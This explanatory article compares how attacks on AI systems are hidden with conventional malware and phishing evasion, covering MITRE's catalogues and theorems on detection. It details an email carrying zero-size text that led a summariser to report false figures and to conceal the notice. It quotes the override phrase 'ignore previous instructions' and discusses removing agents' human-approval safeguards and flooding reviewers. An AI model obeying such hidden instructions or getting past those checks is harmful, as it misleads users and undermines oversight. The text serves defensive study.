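# How Attackers Hide Attacks on AI Systems, and How This Differs from Malware and Phishing Evasion

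## Background: how attacks are hidden in conventional security, and what an attack on an AI system has to hide from

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make a model, or the software around it, do something its users or developer do not want. It can arrive as a typed prompt, a web page, a file or a batch of training data. People may look at that material before it takes effect, and programs usually screen it, so the attacker often has to get past both. Writers of malware (malicious software) faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they began hiding their code from antivirus programs. Senders of phishing messages, which impersonate a bank or a colleague to steal passwords or money, later learned to hide their web pages from scanners. How far such methods carry over to AI systems depends on what each one hides and from which observer.

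### One email and its observers

Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, describes a laboratory test that the security company Forcepoint ran on an email summariser. Most emails are sent as HTML, the markup language of web pages, which lets the sender set the size and colour of text. Gibney put a passage of white text with a font size of zero between two paragraphs of a business email. Outlook, the recipient's mail program, showed only a slightly larger gap above the sign-off. An Outlook add-in then passed the email's headers and body to a short script, which combined them into a single prompt and sent it to a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic) with a one-line instruction to summarise the email. The recipient saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009, including 472 from the hidden passage. That passage was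 a notice in plain English that described the visible text as an outdated draft, gave different figures, and included a request that the summary mention neither the notice nor the draft.

All ten summaries of this email gave a false date and time and an invoice total of EUR 46,200, more than five times the real amount. Ten summaries of a clean copy contained neither error. Those ten also included a person's name and a deadline from the visible text, which the first ten all omitted.

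Gibney's ten-out-of-ten result is closer to one result repeated than to ten independent trials, because every run used the same message and the same model, with the model's randomness set to its minimum. The summariser also had no safeguards, by design. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how other products would behave. There is better evidence that the effect exists outside this laboratory. IT Brew's *In summary researcher demos prompt injection attack on Gemini* (2025) reports that 0din, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, described the same trick against Google's Gemini, in which an invisible passage in an email led the assistant to add a false warning, with the attacker's telephone number, to its summary. *The hidden threat in email summarization*, from the mail-security vendor Libraesva, mentions a similar result with a commercial browser extension.

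The recipient is the most obvious observer of such an email, and could notice something in either the message or the summary. Zero-size text hides the passage in the message, but the summary could still reveal it, so the passage included a request to leave the notice out.

A mail filter runs earlier, on the server that accepts the message. According to Libraesva, most filters look for content that the recipient will see or that will run on the recipient's machine, such as spam, infected attachments and links to known bad sites. Gibney's passage was a few sentences of business English. Libraesva adds that security tools typically flag tiny or white-on-white text but leave it in the message, where a summariser will still read it.

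Some systems also have a prompt filter, a program that checks text just before it reaches the model. Gibney's system had none, but the zero font size would not have hidden the passage from one, because the filter would have received all 1,009 characters. Getting past it would have depended on the wording. Zero font size also doesn't hide text from a log reviewer, an analyst who reads stored prompts and answers afterwards. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests that operators consider logging a model's full input and output along with its actions. In a plain-text log, the hidden passage is as legible as the rest, and it probably escapes notice only because few people read the logs of routine summaries.

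So the font size hides the passage only from the recipient, and it may even make the attack easier to detect. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, quotes a specialist who thinks deliberate concealment is much easier to detect than an injected instruction, because a program can look for large differences between the visible text and the text a machine receives. This check would produce some false alarms, since many newsletters contain a hidden line of preview text for the inbox list. But a few hundred invisible characters in the middle of an invoice are unlikely to have an innocent purpose.

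### How malware and phishing hide

Early antivirus programs relied on signatures, fixed patterns such as a byte sequence from a known virus. Later products added sandboxes, which are isolated machines where suspicious files are run and observed, and monitors that record what programs do on a computer in normal use. Most conventional hiding methods can be understood as ways to evade one of these detectors.

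Packing and encryption hide a program's code from signatures. A packer compresses or encrypts the program and attaches a short routine that reverses the process. When someone opens the file, the routine restores the original code in memory and runs it, but a signature for that code matches nothing in the file on disk. The unpacking routine stays the same from copy to copy, so antivirus companies can write a signature for it. These signatures cause false alarms, because makers of legitimate software also pack their programs to save space or deter copying.

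Polymorphic code removes that fixed point. Each copy of the virus has a new encryption key and a new decryption routine, with junk instructions added or the steps reordered. Any two copies may share no byte sequence that a signature could match, but they all decrypt to the same payload, the part that does the harm. Defenders responded by running the file in an emulator until it decrypted itself, then applying the signature.

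Sandbox evasion exploits the limits of such test runs. The malware checks for signs of an artificial machine, such as virtual hardware, an empty documents folder or a mouse that never moves, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. Cruder versions wait before doing anything harmful. A sandbox with a long queue of files can run each one for only a few minutes, so a program that sleeps for an hour will look harmless.

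Some attackers use almost no malware. Operating systems come with command shells, schedulers and remote-administration tools, and an intruder with a stolen password can use these to copy files or create accounts. Security people call this living off the land. Defenders have no foreign file to scan, and an administrator might routinely type the same commands, so they have to work out each command's purpose from who ran it, when, and what came before.

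Phishing sites evade detection through cloaking. Before responding, the server checks each visitor's network address, country or browser type, or looks for signs of automation. It sends the fake login form to most visitors but a harmless page to any that look like security scanners, so the scanner correctly classifies the page it fetched as harmless.

Low-and-slow attacks evade detectors that count events. If a system raises an alarm at ten failed logins per account per hour, an attacker can try one password on each of several thousand accounts, then try another the next day. This takes longer, but no single account comes near the threshold, even though the total number of guesses may be large.

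An intruder with enough privileges can also stop the security software or delete its records. This prevents the software from reporting the attack but doesn't make the attack itself less conspicuous. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, used to list both hiding an attack and disabling defences under "Defense Evasion". Version 19 split that heading into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

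### Parser differentials

Another conventional way to hide an attack is the parser differential, and the invoice email is almost an example of one. A parser is the part of a program that turns raw bytes into something structured, such as a web page. In a parser differential, two programs parse the same bytes differently, so one misses what the other acts on. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, analyzed this problem in network intrusion detection systems, which copy the traffic on a network and search it for signatures.

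Such a monitor is a different machine from the one under attack, so it has to predict how the target will handle each packet (a small unit of data sent across a network). Suppose the monitor is looking for the signature "phf", the name of a vulnerable web script. The attacker sends those three letters with extra letters in between, and puts each extra letter in a packet with a wrong checksum, the number a receiver uses to detect transmission errors. The target discards the faulty packets and assembles "phf", but a monitor that does not verify checksums keeps the extra letters and finds no match. Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. A stricter monitor is less vulnerable to insertion but more likely to discard packets that the target accepts, and so miss part of an attack. The monitor therefore has to handle packets the way the target does.

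The monitor reconstructs the bytes on the wire, $b$, as $m(b)$, and the target reconstructs them as $t(b)$. The monitor searches $m(b)$ for signatures, but $t(b)$ causes the damage. A clean verdict is therefore informative only if $m(b)$ and $t(b)$ match, at least in the features that the signature covers.

Sometimes the monitor cannot determine $t$. The Internet Protocol lets a sender break a packet into fragments, each with a number for its position, and fragments can overlap, with different contents for the same position. Ptacek and Newsham list how six operating systems of the time handled these overlaps. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first, while 4.4BSD, Linux, HP-UX and Irix let newer data overwrite older data in some overlaps. The same fragments can therefore form an attack on a BSD machine and meaningless data on a Windows machine, and a monitor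 cannot reliably reconstruct what the target will see without information about its operating system. A packet's hop limit creates a similar problem, because the attacker can set it high enough for the packet to reach the monitor but too low for it to reach the target.

Ptacek and Newsham then tested four of the most popular products, using a FreeBSD machine as the target so they could print what a real system received. All four missed the attack in every fragmentation test they could run, including the easiest, in which ordinary fragments arrived in order. (One product could reassemble fragments but still failed to find signatures in fragmented connections.) We can therefore learn little about overlap from their test with overlapping fragments, because the products had already failed at something simpler.

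Bugs of that sort can be fixed, but the monitor can't resolve the ambiguity without a second source of information, such as a record of which operating system each machine runs. Without one, it can still report that the traffic is abnormal, because honest senders rarely produce overlapping fragments, but not what the traffic meant. The specialist in ReversingLabs makes a similar point about invisible text in emails.

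Ptacek and Newsham describe another weakness, which does not depend on parsing. A passive monitor fails open, meaning that the network keeps running without it if it crashes, whereas a good firewall fails closed and lets nothing through. An attacker can crash the monitor from outside, for example by sending masses of packet fragments but never the rest of the packets, until the monitor runs out of memory. This has the same effect as stopping the security software, but the attacker doesn't have to break into the machine that runs it.

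In Gibney's email, a person replaces the monitor. Here $m(b)$ is the page that Outlook displays and $t(b)$ is the prompt that the script assembles, and neither program has a bug. Gibney recommends extracting the text that the recipient can actually see and passing only that to the model, which amounts to forcing $m$ and $t$ to agree. This would have stopped the attack, but it would not stop an instruction in visible text. People often ask for a summary so that they don't have to read the message, so an attacker may not always need to hide the instruction by changing the font size.

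### The parts of an AI system

A summariser is one of the simplest systems that use a language model. A company might instead run an assistant that can both answer questions about invoices and pay them.

The developer writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that goes before everything else the model receives. An employee then asks whether a supplier's bill is due. A retrieval component searches the company's emails and documents for relevant passages and pastes them into the prompt, so that the model can answer from material outside its training data. An outsider's text can enter at this step, since anyone can send the company an email.

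Next, a tokeniser cuts the assembled prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. A misspelt or oddly spaced word can become a quite different sequence of numbers, even though a person can read it easily. The language model uses the numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token given the ones so far, $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Software picks a token, appends it, and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

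If the model can also trigger actions, the assistant is an agent with tools. The model outputs the name of a tool, such as a search or a bank transfer, and the details to fill in. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. A successful attack on an agent can therefore cause a payment, not just a false summary as with a summariser. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

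Filters, also called guardrails, can sit before the model, after it, or both. Some are lists of forbidden patterns, which are a form of signature. Many are classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, here "harmless" or "malicious". A classifier usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Moving the threshold to miss fewer attacks produces more false positives, and moving it the other way does the reverse. A filter can also be a second language model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that models used this way can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. A filter and the model it protects may also use different tokenisers, which makes a parser differential possible.

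The connections between these parts deserve as much scrutiny as the parts themselves. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) used full access to attack deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. The vulnerabilities they found were often in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models acted on data they had not been prepared to handle. The examples come mostly from computer vision and predate current assistants, but a chain of retrieval, filter, model and tools is structured in the same way.

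### Prompt injection, jailbreak, and two meanings of evasion

Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The attacker places instructions in material that a language model will process. The injection is indirect when a third party puts them in a web page, an email or a document, as in Gibney's test. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids, for instance by presenting the request as role-play. The techniques overlap, since a hostile document can contain a jailbreak. Who the attacker is determines whom the attack must be hidden from. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, and has to evade only filters and whoever reviews the developer's logs. In an indirect injection the user is often the victim,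 so the attacker has to keep the user from noticing.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases, and if a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type SQL and have the database run it. Vassilev and colleagues see a similar flaw in language-model applications, where instructions and data arrive through the same channel. David C agrees that the two look alike but considers the comparison dangerous, because SQL injection can be fully prevented. A parameterised query sends the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such separation. In David C's example, a recruiter's request to score a CV and a hidden line in the CV calling for an interview both become tokens in one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers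 can reduce the risk by training a model to prioritise certain instructions or by marking which part of the prompt is data, but David C doubts that anything will remove it entirely.

Malware has to contain code that a processor will run, so a detector has something definite to look for, even if only after decryption. An injected instruction is ordinary language. A filter can block a well-known phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword it in endless ways, and David C advises against relying on lists of blocked phrases.

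"Evasion" has two meanings, and both appear in the literature on AI security. In security generally, it covers anything an attacker does to keep an attack from being noticed or stopped, from packing a virus to switching off the antivirus program. In machine learning, the meaning is narrower. Vassilev and colleagues describe an evasion attack as making adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that a model misclassifies them. (Ptacek and Newsham use the word more narrowly still, for the case in which the monitor discards a packet that the target accepts.) Below, the word has the broad meaning unless the context is plainly a machine-learning experiment.

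Evasion can be mistaken for prompt injection. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reports on phishing emails that carried invisible passages from old Adidas newsletters and romance novels, so that AI mail scanners might take the scam for harmless marketing. This is evasion in the machine-learning sense, because the filler dilutes the suspicious content until a detector gives the wrong verdict. The researchers in that report call the method indirect prompt injection, but the filler contains no instruction, although it is hidden with the same styling as the text in Gibney's example. This form of evasion is old, and the demonstrations against spam filters that Vassilev and colleagues cite go back to 2004. It is also crude, but Evtimov and colleagues argue that real attackers have little reason to restrict themselves to the tiny alterations that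 most research studies, and that much simpler attacks are likelier and just as hard to stop.

### Three questions about any method

One can compare even methods as different as these by asking what the attacker hides, from whom, and what the hiding must leave intact for the attack to work.

Attackers often hide only part of an attack. Gibney's email hides the existence of a passage from its reader. A packed virus is a visible file with unreadable contents. An intruder who uses the administrator's own tools leaves every command in the records and hides only their purpose. These attacks call for different defences, because a program that compares visible with invisible text will catch the email but is useless against a command that anyone can read.

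An attacker has to consider each observer separately, as the email shows, and a method that hides an attack from one can expose it to another. Encoding an instruction in an unusual alphabet might get it past a prompt filter, but a human reader would immediately notice something odd. An attacker who has to get past both will probably need two methods that don't interfere with each other.

Attacks on AI systems differ most from malware in how much of the attack must survive intact. A packed program has to unpack into exactly the original instructions, since one wrong byte may crash it. Network attacks must also survive transit. Ptacek and Newsham point out that routers refuse to forward packets with certain malformed headers, so attacks that rely on those headers never reach the target. Hidden text in an email has to survive transport too. In Gibney's test, Outlook stripped the hiding styles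 from text pasted into a new message but left them intact in a message sent by a program. Beyond that, only the instruction's meaning has to survive, so the attacker can rephrase, translate or reorder it with a freedom that no virus writer has.

The same looseness makes the outcome less certain. A correctly unpacked virus runs every time on the machine it was written for, but a model may not follow an instruction in an email. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system. David C also expects attackers to need several tries, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. Attackers therefore have to hide their failed attempts too, unless they can practice on a private copy of the system.

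## What the official catalogues count as evasion

ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry called Verify Attack for testing an attack beforehand, for instance on a private copy of the model. MITRE does not classify this as evasion. Security teams use such catalogues to decide what to look for, so the classification has practical effects.

ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, the older catalogue for conventional systems. A tactic is something the attacker wants at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, justify a separate catalogue by arguing that traditional security models don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. Even so, ATLAS borrows most of its tactics from ATT&CK, including evasion.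 In release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), fourteen of the sixteen tactics link to one in ATT&CK, and the exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

### Hiding and disabling in ATT&CK

In April 2026, ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth covers behaviour that blends in with normal operations, so that security tools keep running but miss the attack. Defense Impairment covers disabling those tools, altering or deleting logs, and interfering with multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity besides a password). The two tactics are separated by the attacker's intent, and some techniques appear under both.

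Stealth usually leaves evidence in the records, but an analyst has to pick it out from many ordinary events. Defense Impairment may mean there are no records, so the analyst has to notice that a machine has stopped producing them. With a single heading for both, a team that was good at searching its logs could look well protected against an attacker who turns logging off.

D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reports that MITRE had announced the plan at ATT&CKcon 6.0, a conference about the catalogue, when the second tactic was still called Impair Defenses. The division remains in version 20, which MITRE dates to 13 October 2026. That version has the same number of tactics for company networks as version 19, and its release notes mention no further change to them.

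Only the labels changed. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that no attacker behaved differently on the day of the release. But SCYTHE, a security vendor, warns that detection rules and exercises that mention Defense Evasion need updating.

Version 19 also added a technique to ATT&CK that is relevant to attacks on language models. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes attackers using invisible Unicode characters in files, scripts or text to get hidden content past both people who look at the file and programs that examine it without running it. In the changelog's description, a script later reassembles the hidden payload. An instruction meant for a language model might not need the script if the model can read the characters directly.

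### What ATLAS puts under Defense Evasion

MITRE has not made the same split in ATLAS. Release 2026.07 still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, which MITRE describes as avoiding detection by "AI-enabled security software" such as malware detectors. MITRE last edited this description in April 2025, although it revised other entries on 31 July 2026. The tactic also still links to ATT&CK's TA0005, which used to be Defense Evasion but is now Stealth, a narrower tactic.

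In its description, MITRE treats AI as the defense that an attacker has to get past. But in most of the techniques it lists under that description, AI is the target, and the defense may be a human reader or a fairly simple scanner.

The release assigns fifteen techniques to the tactic, plus one sub-technique, Citations. Each has a maturity grade, which MITRE introduced in September 2025 to record the level of evidence for a technique's use. The lowest grade, Feasible, means the technique has worked in a research setting. Demonstrated means it has worked against a realistic system, and Realized means attackers have used it in a real incident.

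The table covers the nine techniques that MITRE had added by the end of September 2025. The second and third columns condense MITRE's descriptions. LLM stands for large language model, and RAG for retrieval-augmented generation.

| Technique | What the attacker hides | From whom | Grade | Link to ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model | What an input really is, such as malware or a faked face | A classifier, such as a malware detector or identity check | Realized | No |
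| LLM Jailbreak | Sometimes the purpose of a request, often nothing | The model's safety training and any filters | Realized | No |
| LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (includes Citations) | That an answer is untrustworthy | The user | Demonstrated | No |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | An instruction, or its meaning | People, filters and other detectors | Demonstrated | No |
| False RAG Entry Injection | A fake document inside a genuine entry | Data-monitoring tools and the model | Demonstrated | No |
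| Impersonation | Who is sending a message | The person who receives it | Realized | Yes |
| Masquerading | What a file is, or where it came from | Users and security tools | Realized | Yes |
| Corrupt AI Model | Malicious code in a model file | A program that scans model files | Realized | No |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Planted instructions, or nothing if the attacker disables a safeguard | Whoever supervises the agent | Demonstrated | No |

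The six later additions include Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion and Exploitation for Defense Evasion, which both link to ATT&CK. These two, along with Impersonation and Masquerading, are the four techniques that MITRE explicitly treats as versions of conventional ones.

A technique without a link can still be an old one, as Corrupt AI Model shows. A program loads a model by turning the stored file back into objects in memory, and some file formats can contain commands that run during this process. The attacker damages the file so that loading fails partway through. A scanner may be unable to read the damaged file, but the victim's computer can run the malicious commands before it reaches the damage. This is a parser differential like the ones Ptacek and Newsham found in how network monitors read packets.

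The other two doubtful cases also have conventional counterparts. Evade AI Model includes hiding malware from an antivirus program, which attackers have done since antivirus programs first appeared, although they now have to change a classifier's score instead of avoiding a signature match. Modify AI Agent Configuration resembles an intruder changing the settings of security software, but an agent's settings can include a system prompt in ordinary language. The safeguard that the attacker removes may be a rule that a person must approve certain actions.

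Some of the missing links may be gaps in the file. MITRE gives none for Reverse Shell, a standard method in which a compromised computer connects out to the attacker and accepts commands. User Execution has no link either, though one of its sub-techniques does. So although a link is decent evidence that a method carries over from conventional security, a missing link is weak evidence that it doesn't.

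### Sorting the techniques by ATT&CK's division

Impersonation, Masquerading and Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion belong under Stealth because the defences keep working but produce the wrong result. LLM Prompt Obfuscation also belongs there, whether the attacker hides the text from a person or encodes it to get past a filter. Corrupt AI Model is slightly less clear because the scanner cannot read the file at all. Stealth is still the better heading, since the attacker has not altered the scanner and it will handle the next file normally.

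Modify AI Agent Configuration is the clearest example of Defense Impairment in the table. MITRE's entry includes disabling settings that stop an agent from taking harmful actions without human oversight. It also covers planting covert instructions in the configuration, which is Stealth. Exploitation for Defense Evasion could be Stealth or Defense Impairment, depending on whether the attacker uses a software flaw to slip past a security program or to stop it.

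LLM Jailbreak fits the division worst. Conventional security software is usually separate from the system it protects, so it makes sense to ask whether an attacker has deceived the software or disabled it. A model that refuses harmful requests is both the defence and the target. A user who persuades it with a role-play scenario has not necessarily hidden anything, because the request may be clear to the model and to anyone who reads the log. The user has not disabled anything permanently either, since the next conversation starts with the refusals intact. MITRE's entry also covers attackers who have access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and edit them to remove the refusals, which is plainly Defense Impairment. The entry therefore includes both temporary persuasion and permanent changes to the model, which need quite different defences.

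LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation is a form of Stealth that is awkward for another reason. The attacker gets the model to make its answer look reliable, for example with an invented citation or a genuine citation to a document that the attacker supplied. In ATT&CK's version of Stealth, security tools keep running but miss the attack. Here there may be no tool, only a user who trusts the answer. The request in Gibney's email to leave the hidden notice out of the summary had a similar purpose. In both cases the attacker uses the compromised system to reassure the person best placed to notice the problem. Conventional intruders have also falsified what an administrator sees on screen, but they had to write code to do it, whereas an attacker may need only a sentence to get a model to mislead its user.

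### Hiding that ATLAS lists elsewhere

The fifteen techniques leave out much evasion in the broad sense, because MITRE classifies each technique by the goals it serves, and an attacker may hide while pursuing any goal. For example, MITRE lists Verify Attack under AI Attack Staging, even though it notes that an attacker who uses few queries or an offline copy may be hard to detect.

Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation is the closest thing in ATLAS to living off the land. The attacker gets an agent to send data out through a tool the agent is allowed to use, such as email, so the theft looks like a legitimate action. MITRE lists it under Exfiltration (the removal of stolen data) and grades it Realized. The same tactic includes LLM Response Rendering, in which the model's answer contains private data that the user's application does not display but sends to the attacker's server when it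 loads an image.

A technique similar to low-and-slow attacks appears under Impact, the tactic for damage and disruption. An attacker who wants to run up a company's computing bill can send a few very demanding queries instead of a flood of simple ones, which MITRE says may be harder to detect and block. This technique has only the Feasible grade.

Impact also includes a technique that closely resembles Defense Impairment but targets people. An attacker floods analysts with false detections, or sends large numbers of trivial requests to the staff who approve an agent's actions. MITRE describes the harm as wasted time, but a reviewer with several hundred approvals to get through will probably also read each one less carefully, and the attacker could slip a harmful action in among them. A team that built its evasion tests only from the Defense Evasion column would not test for any of this.

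### NIST's narrower definition

The narrower sense of evasion in the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, can be put in terms of a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ that it classifies correctly. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) = t,$$

where $t$ is the wrong category that the attacker wants. The attacker does this while the model is in use, without altering its training.

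Here the attacker is trying to deceive the model. Gibney's email does not qualify, because the font size hid the text from a person and the model read every word correctly. Of the nine techniques in the table, only Evade AI Model comes close, and MITRE marks it as applying only to predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score things rather than generate text. The match is still imperfect because ATLAS includes deepfakes, which can be entirely synthetic, with no genuine input to change slightly. MITRE also says of adversarial data in general that the changes are typically too small for a person to notice, but that the attacker may not need them to be.

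A success rate for "evasion" in a machine-learning paper usually measures how often a model misjudges an altered input. That rate can't be compared directly with the share of hidden instructions that a user fails to notice, even though ATLAS lists both techniques under the same tactic.

### What an entry is evidence of

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as based on real-world observations, so an entry in it is good evidence that attackers have used that technique. An entry in ATLAS may rest on research alone, so the grades are useful. Of the nine techniques in the table, MITRE grades five as Realized and four as Demonstrated.

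The grades don't measure how common a technique is or how often it works. One incident could be enough for a grade of Realized, and a technique that works once in a thousand attempts can have the same grade as one that works nearly every time. Counting entries doesn't measure these things either, because some entries cover much more than others. MITRE's description of LLM Jailbreak lists nine common prompting strategies, as well as automated searches and editing model weights, while Corrupt AI Model covers only one method.

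The grades can also be wrong. MITRE gives Deepfake-Assisted Phishing the lowest grade, Feasible, although the same entry describes extensive campaigns and cites a reported loss of $25 million at the engineering firm Arup. By MITRE's definitions, the grade should be Realized. The most likely explanation is that nobody updated it, and other grades could be out of date for the same reason.

MITRE grades all three techniques in the table that involve hidden prompts, planted documents or falsely reassuring answers as Demonstrated. It gives indirect prompt injection the same grade, but grades direct injection, in which the attacker is the user, as Realized. Taken at face value, the Demonstrated grades mean that MITRE knew of no real attack of these kinds by July 2026. The real phishing emails padded with newsletter text belong under Evade AI Model instead. Given the deepfake example, however, the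 low grades are only weak evidence that attackers have not used these methods.

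## What can be proved about detecting a hidden attack

Catalogues record attacks that have already worked somewhere, while a theorem about detection can also cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. But the theorem applies only when its assumptions hold, so its usefulness to a defender depends on how closely a real system fits them.

### No program recognises every virus

The oldest of these theorems concerns computer viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) imagined a detector $D$ that correctly labels any program as a virus or harmless. He then described a program that runs $D$ on its own code. If $D$ labels the program a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If $D$ labels it harmless, it infects other files. $D$ is wrong either way, so virus detection is undecidable, meaning that no program can do it correctly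 for every input.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* proves that perfect detection is impossible by starting from ordinary programs rather than a contrived one like Cohen's. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. For any program $P$, we can make a new one that first runs $P$ on temporary copies of the user's files and then infects a real file. The new program infects something only if $P$ stops. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether $P$ stops, which Turing proved impossible in general. Similar arguments work for almost any behaviour a program might have, a generalisation known as Rice's theorem, so a better definition of "malicious" would not make perfect detection possible.

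Antivirus software can still be useful despite these limits. A detector that always finishes must be wrong about some programs, but its users may never open those programs. Cohen noted that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, for instance by looking for a fixed first line, but that some virus can get around any given scheme. He suggested tolerating both false alarms and missed viruses to catch a large number, and Evans describes antivirus companies as making this trade-off. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many states, so a detector could in principle simulate a program until a state repeated, but even a tiny computer has far too many states for this to be practical.

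3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) discusses Cohen's theorem and a later theorem that undetectable viruses exist. Under Cohen's theorem, each virus could still have its own detector. The later theorem shows that some viruses keep changing as they spread, so that no error-free detector can recognize all their forms.

A detector can also watch a program run instead of predicting what it will do. Cohen thought perfect detection by behaviour was impossible too, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. By his definition, even a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable code) is a virus if it compiles a new version of itself. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect behavioural detector, and thinks the difficulty is defining malicious behaviour.

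Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, partly reconcile these views. They prove that a monitor can enforce a rule without error if the rule is a list of forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action in time to stop it. For an assistant that pays invoices, a ban on transfers to unapproved accounts is such a rule, but a ban on fraudulent transfers is not, because the same transfer could be honest or fraudulent.

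Amer and colleagues also extend the older result to filters on a language model's output. Assuming the model can produce any finite string of characters, they show that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but the set of programs that would perform a harmful action is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Every filter for an undecidable set is wrong about infinitely many outputs, because a programmer could correct a finite number of errors with a list of exceptions and make the filter perfect.

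A filter can make infinitely many errors only if there are infinitely many outputs to judge. Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and an exact filter for those exists in principle, even if only as an impossibly long table. The theorem also sets no minimum on the average error, so a filter could still be right nearly all the time in ordinary use, although an attacker will search for the inputs it gets wrong. Amer and colleagues have a theorem about messages that lead a recipient to cause harm, but it assumes a recipient that carries out any program exactly, with no limit on time or memory. They caution that an agent that reads documents does not fit this description. Undecidability therefore matters most for filters that judge code, and much less for filters that judge ordinary sentences.

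### Detecting an altered input

Classifiers that resist adversarial examples are hard to build, so many researchers have tried to build ones that detect them and decline to answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that, if one ignores computing time, detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly only by a factor of two in the size of the alteration.

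Let $d$ measure the distance between two inputs, for example how much the pixels of two images differ. Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for an input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Requiring a correct label for $x$ rules out a detector that rejects everything. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

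The classifier receives an altered input $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away from an original $x$ that it does not know. If the detector gives $\hat{x}$ a label, the classifier uses it. Otherwise the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds, since $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. It may find some other input $x'$ first, but then

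$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

Since $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, a robust detector that accepts $x'$ must label it correctly. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would be far too slow to deploy this classifier with a neural network, but the classifier is useful for checking claims about detectors. It needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. So if a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any known one, there is reason to doubt them, even though the classifier is slow.

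Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed it. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for alterations measuring up to 2.9 on one distance scale. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, but the best existing classifier reached only 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors with stronger attacks.

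Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. Defences with a mathematical guarantee fit this pattern well. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness steps, and one detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8 steps.

The theorem shows that robust detection would make robust classification possible too, but it does not rule out either. It does not apply directly to hidden instructions, because it concerns alterations that leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, a malicious file is still malicious after an attacker adds junk bytes to it. Adding an instruction to a harmless email makes the email malicious, which changes the correct answer. The proof also needs a measure of distance that satisfies the inequality above.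 Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, which cover one area of an image, does not.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

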